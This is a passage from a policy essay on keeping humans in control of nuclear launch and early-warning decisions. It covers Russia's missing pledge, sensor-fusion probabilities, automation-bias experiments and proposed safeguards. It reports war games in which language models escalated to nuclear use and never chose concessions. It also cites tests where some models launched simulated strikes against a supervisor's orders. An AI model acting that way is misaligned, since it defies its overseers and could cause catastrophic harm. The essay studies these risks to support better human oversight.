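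Countries without nuclear weapons continued to ask for more. On December 4, 2026, the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI.

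### Whether Russia has made the pledge

Russia has probably not made an equivalent pledge. The best evidence is the preamble to resolution 80/23, in which the UN General Assembly listed the promises that nuclear powers had made by December 2025. It credited China and the United States with the Lima sentence, and Britain and France with their promise of human control. Russia is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers not listed. The drafters had good reason to include a Russian promise if they knew of one, because they were urging other governments to make "similar explicit declarations". Putin had an obvious occasion to make one in the Shenzhen declaration eleven months later, but it has no such clause.

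Russian officials have talked about subjects other than launch decisions. After the summit, Putin said the leaders had held "an open discussion" that perhaps none of them had expected. Before it, his aide Yuri Ushakov had spoken of the three countries' wartime alliance, the Arms Control Association reports. On AI, Russia prefers to discuss access to the technology. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative, said its main message was that AI is a technology for everyone and for good. The text explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

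Having a system like Perimeter would not necessarily explain Russia's refusal to make the pledge. In the most detailed account of Perimeter, an officer in a bunker makes the final decision. If Russia's present system works that way, Putin could truthfully repeat the Lima sentence without changing the system, because the sentence does not specify which human must be in control.

Russia's silence is also consistent with other explanations. Russian leaders may want their enemies to be unsure how retaliation would work, because that uncertainty helps deter an attack. They may be saving the promise to trade for something in a wider negotiation. They may also dislike adopting a formula that Washington worked out first with its allies and then with Beijing, especially since the allied version appeared in a paper condemning their war. Or the system may have a mode that bypasses the crew, which Russia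 would have to give up to make the pledge truthfully.

American and Chinese diplomats could use the dialogue promised in Shenzhen to ask Russia to adopt the Lima sentence, which all three governments could accept without agreeing on numbers of weapons. Russia would find it awkward to refuse in front of China, because it could no longer treat the promise as an American idea. If Russia accepted, the diplomats would still need to ask whether a launch decision is under human control when a machine gives a duty officer the authority to launch.

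## AI that informs the decision: what the promise leaves open

Even if Russia made the same promise as China and the United States, a leader of any of the three countries could keep it and still start a nuclear war because he believed a machine's false warning or followed its bad advice. The commission deliberately left warning and advice open to AI, hoping that better software would prevent false alarms. That hope is reasonable only if the software's mistakes are independent of the other evidence that reaches the leader.

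### What a second sensor is worth

The commission's case depends on combining sensors. A reflection that triggers a false alarm from a satellite camera should not trigger one from a radar, so software that compares the two could dismiss an alarm that only one of them raises.

Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given interval is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 interval in 100,000. If each interval lasts ten minutes, that is one false alarm about every two years and one attack about every 190 years. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

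(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.0098

So one alarm means about a 1% chance of attack. The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1.

If a second sensor has the same figures and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will give a false alarm in the same interval only once in 10 billion intervals, or about every 190,000 years. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99.9%. A system that waits for both sensors to agree will miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%, but the gain in reliability far outweighs this drawback. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of early warning has to explain why that gain is worth giving up.

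The gain disappears if one faulty model interprets the data from both sensors, because the model makes the same mistake twice. Two alarms then still mean about a 1% chance of attack. Most real systems would fall between fully independent and fully shared errors, and even a small overlap would remove much of the gain.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a common fault | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
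|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Designers would find it hard to prove that two models share few errors. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers might train both models on the same simulated attacks and give them the same blind spot. An enemy could also feed false data to both. The five missile reports that Stanislav Petrov saw all came from one system, so they were much weaker evidence than five independent reports would have been.

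The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack in the next interval at 1 in 100,000, a single alarm raises it to about 50%. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to 99%. Software that assesses an enemy's intentions can therefore be as dangerous as software that interprets radar data. If it wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to strike, an ordinary sensor fault a few minutes later will look like confirmation.

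### Whether a person would catch the mistake

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised human involvement in "informing" the president as well as in carrying out his order, so an officer should see a warning before the president does. That officer works like another sensor. If he passes on 99% of real alarms and rejects 99% of false ones, his approval raises the chance that a single alarm is real from 1% to about 50%. If he approves everything the machine reports, the chance stays at 1%.

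The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people check machines in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for people working without one. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges showed that it was mistaken. An officer who let through 65% of false alarms would raise the chance in the example from 1% to only about 1.5%.

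The volunteers were students, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. But much like people on warning duty, they were watching for rare events with a mostly reliable aid.

In a later experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the confidence of the advice also mattered.

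These results suggest that training might help, but that a little training could make things worse. They also show that people sometimes reject good advice from a machine, which in a warning center could mean dismissing a real attack. Neither experiment tested professional warning crews, who practice constantly and work under strict procedures, so the size of the bias in a real command center is unknown.

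Kahn has since become more critical of the usual safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) connects it with the habit of leaving mental work to a tool. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that such software can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control.

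### What the King's College simulations counted

Bad advice is a different problem from a false alarm, because an AI system can recommend something reckless even when its information is accurate. The best-known evidence is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a King's College London study published in February 2026. Payne had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

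On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time.

Many news reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explains that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target in the region of the fighting. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns.

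Other figures have added to the confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, because both sides also made nuclear threats in 95% of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says that about 75% involved tactical weapons. That is probably an average across the models, since Claude crossed the threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The figure for all games is higher because a game counted even if only one player crossed the threshold.

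All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the simulation raised it at random. Payne included such accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorized acts, giving each action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe. The totals count GPT-5.2's two accidents as all-out war, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidental.

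No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. This is perhaps more worrying than the 95%. Threats also rarely worked. After a model used a tactical weapon, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. A president who receives a missile warning has a deadline too, so tests without time pressure could make an advisory system look much safer than it is. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them extreme. In one, each side was told it faced certain destruction if it didn't act first. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

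### Why a simulation is not a command staff

The game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities also had less effect on territory until someone had used a tactical weapon. The game didn't show the models the numbers behind these rules, but it did show them territory changing hands. A model playing to win therefore had some reason to use a nuclear weapon, and might have behaved differently if the score had counted deaths.

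Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that has helped restrain human leaders. That could be true, but a game that rewards escalation cannot show it, especially without human players for comparison. He also says 21 games are too few to be confident about every result and that newer models may behave differently.

The larger gap is that the models played presidents with no staff around them, whereas the practical concern is software that advises a president. In practice, officers can question advice and a leader can ignore it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that armed forces already use models to advise human strategists. To measure the danger of such advice, researchers would need to put similar staffs through the same crisis, some with a model and some without,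 and compare their decisions.

Other studies support part of his finding. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarizes a study in which every model tested escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common overall and violent or nuclear ones were rare. It also describes tests of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The difference between rare nuclear use in one simulation and 95% in another suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers design the game.

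A model's advice also depends on how officers ask for it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed a model's decisions. It also reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines this language effect. Even if a model's average answer is sensible, this instability makes it a problematic adviser, because two officers could ask about the same crisis and receive opposite recommendations. If the model gave both officers the same answer, they still would not have two independent opinions.

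### What is known about current use

Little public information exists about AI in nuclear command, and the available accounts disagree. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are "racing" to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems, but he does not name any nuclear system that uses it. Scharre and Depp consider nuclear uses a low priority at the Pentagon.

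The clearest American example they give is cybersecurity for nuclear command networks. Cybersecurity software doesn't recommend launches, but if it mistakes normal traffic for an intrusion, it could lead officers to believe that an enemy is trying to cut off their communications. Strategic Command has not said publicly how much of its AI-assisted data analysis feeds into nuclear warnings.

Military use of AI is much more advanced in conventional war. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Axios reports that American forces used Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Neither operation shows what software a president would consult in a nuclear crisis. But a conventional war could lead to a nuclear crisis, and officers who rely on a tool during the war are likely to want it in the crisis too.

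Less is known about China. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He was writing about warfare in general and cited American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so his remarks offer little evidence about Chinese nuclear forces.

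Russia is even harder to assess. Perimeter did not need AI to work, and it is not publicly known whether Russia has since added any. Kimball's general statement is weak evidence that it has.

### Proposals that go further

In September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, two researchers proposed more specific rules in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. The researchers, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, belong to an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

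Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Otherwise, he warns, they could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. The Lima sentence already allows this, because it does not specify which human must be in control. A useful definition would have to state who decides, when, and what that person must be able to check.

The dialogue's experience suggests this would be slow. Its members chose to write parallel lists of AI terms, one by each country's experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* appeared in August 2024, and the group added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. These were unofficial experts who wanted to agree, and governments would be more cautious when defining a term that affects their nuclear forces.

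Another proposal would limit AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These rules would address a danger that a promise about launch decisions leaves out. If a program malfunctioned and damaged a rival's command network, the rival might have minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming.

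Sisson's rules are weaker than James Acton's proposed pledge against any hacking of nuclear command systems, because they still permit an attack that a human orders. That makes them easier for governments to accept. They would prevent accidents, but the victim of an attack would have just as much reason to panic, since it would still fear that an enemy was deliberately cutting off its leaders.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could quickly tell the other that an operation was accidental or that it was still investigating. In The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing hotline about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.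 A hotline could help calm a long crisis, but it would probably be too slow for a missile warning.

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to begin technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. They resemble the "tripwires" the commission recommended in 2021. Firebreaks could block a false order from a faulty program, but not a genuine order from a president who believed a false warning. They would have to let every genuine order through, or they would weaken deterrence.

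Broader calls to limit AI in warning systems would address that earlier mistake. A ban is the simplest limit, but it would also prohibit the sensor fusion the commission wanted. The arithmetic supports a narrower rule, under which a country could use AI to read its sensors if at least one source of warning did not depend on the same model, training data or network. Officers would also need to see each sensor's reading before the software combined the readings. This would preserve much of the benefit of a second sensor and give the person in the loop something to check.

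IAPS has similar aims for decision support in general and recommends clear human accountability, research on reliability, procurement standards that make systems easier to monitor, and training for commanders as well as operators. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) suggests that Washington and Beijing formally acknowledge the danger of relying too much on military AI, since neither can assume its own officers are immune. An acknowledgment might help the two militaries compare their training, though it would not stop anyone from trusting a bad warning.

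### The case for a narrow promise

One objection to a wider promise is that it would be harder to get. No nuclear power voted for the UN resolution on entire command systems, while China and the United States agreed on the launch decision alone. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to the Reuters report. Finding the right negotiators could also be difficult, because one Chinese diplomatic department handles both AI and nuclear arms control, while several agencies in Washington share responsibility for AI. A wider pledge would also be at least as hard to verify as one limited to the launch decision.

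These are good reasons not to wait for a treaty, but weaker reasons to reject the rules themselves. A government would gain from independent warning systems even if its rivals never adopted them, because it would be less likely to start a war by mistake. It could make the change without negotiating or revealing anything. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards, but governments can start adopting such safeguards on their own.

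The safety objection is harder to dismiss. If AI can remove false alarms, a country that keeps it out of early warning may be accepting a greater risk of accidental war. It might also lose time, since faster analysis could give a president another minute or two to think. Critics of AI in warning systems rarely compare its errors with those of the officers and older software it would replace, and Petrov's false alarm came from a system that predated modern AI. But engineers have had decades to find the faults in old systems, while a new model could fail in ways nobody has seen. A government could reduce that risk by running the new software alongside the old for several years without letting the new software raise an alarm.

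Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a remedy that does not depend on how good the software is. If a leader does not have to launch before enemy missiles land, a false alarm will become clear in about half an hour, when nothing arrives. American presidents could probably wait that long. Waiting would be much harder for a government that expects to lose its leaders or its communications in that time, and it would have more reason to act on its machines' output.
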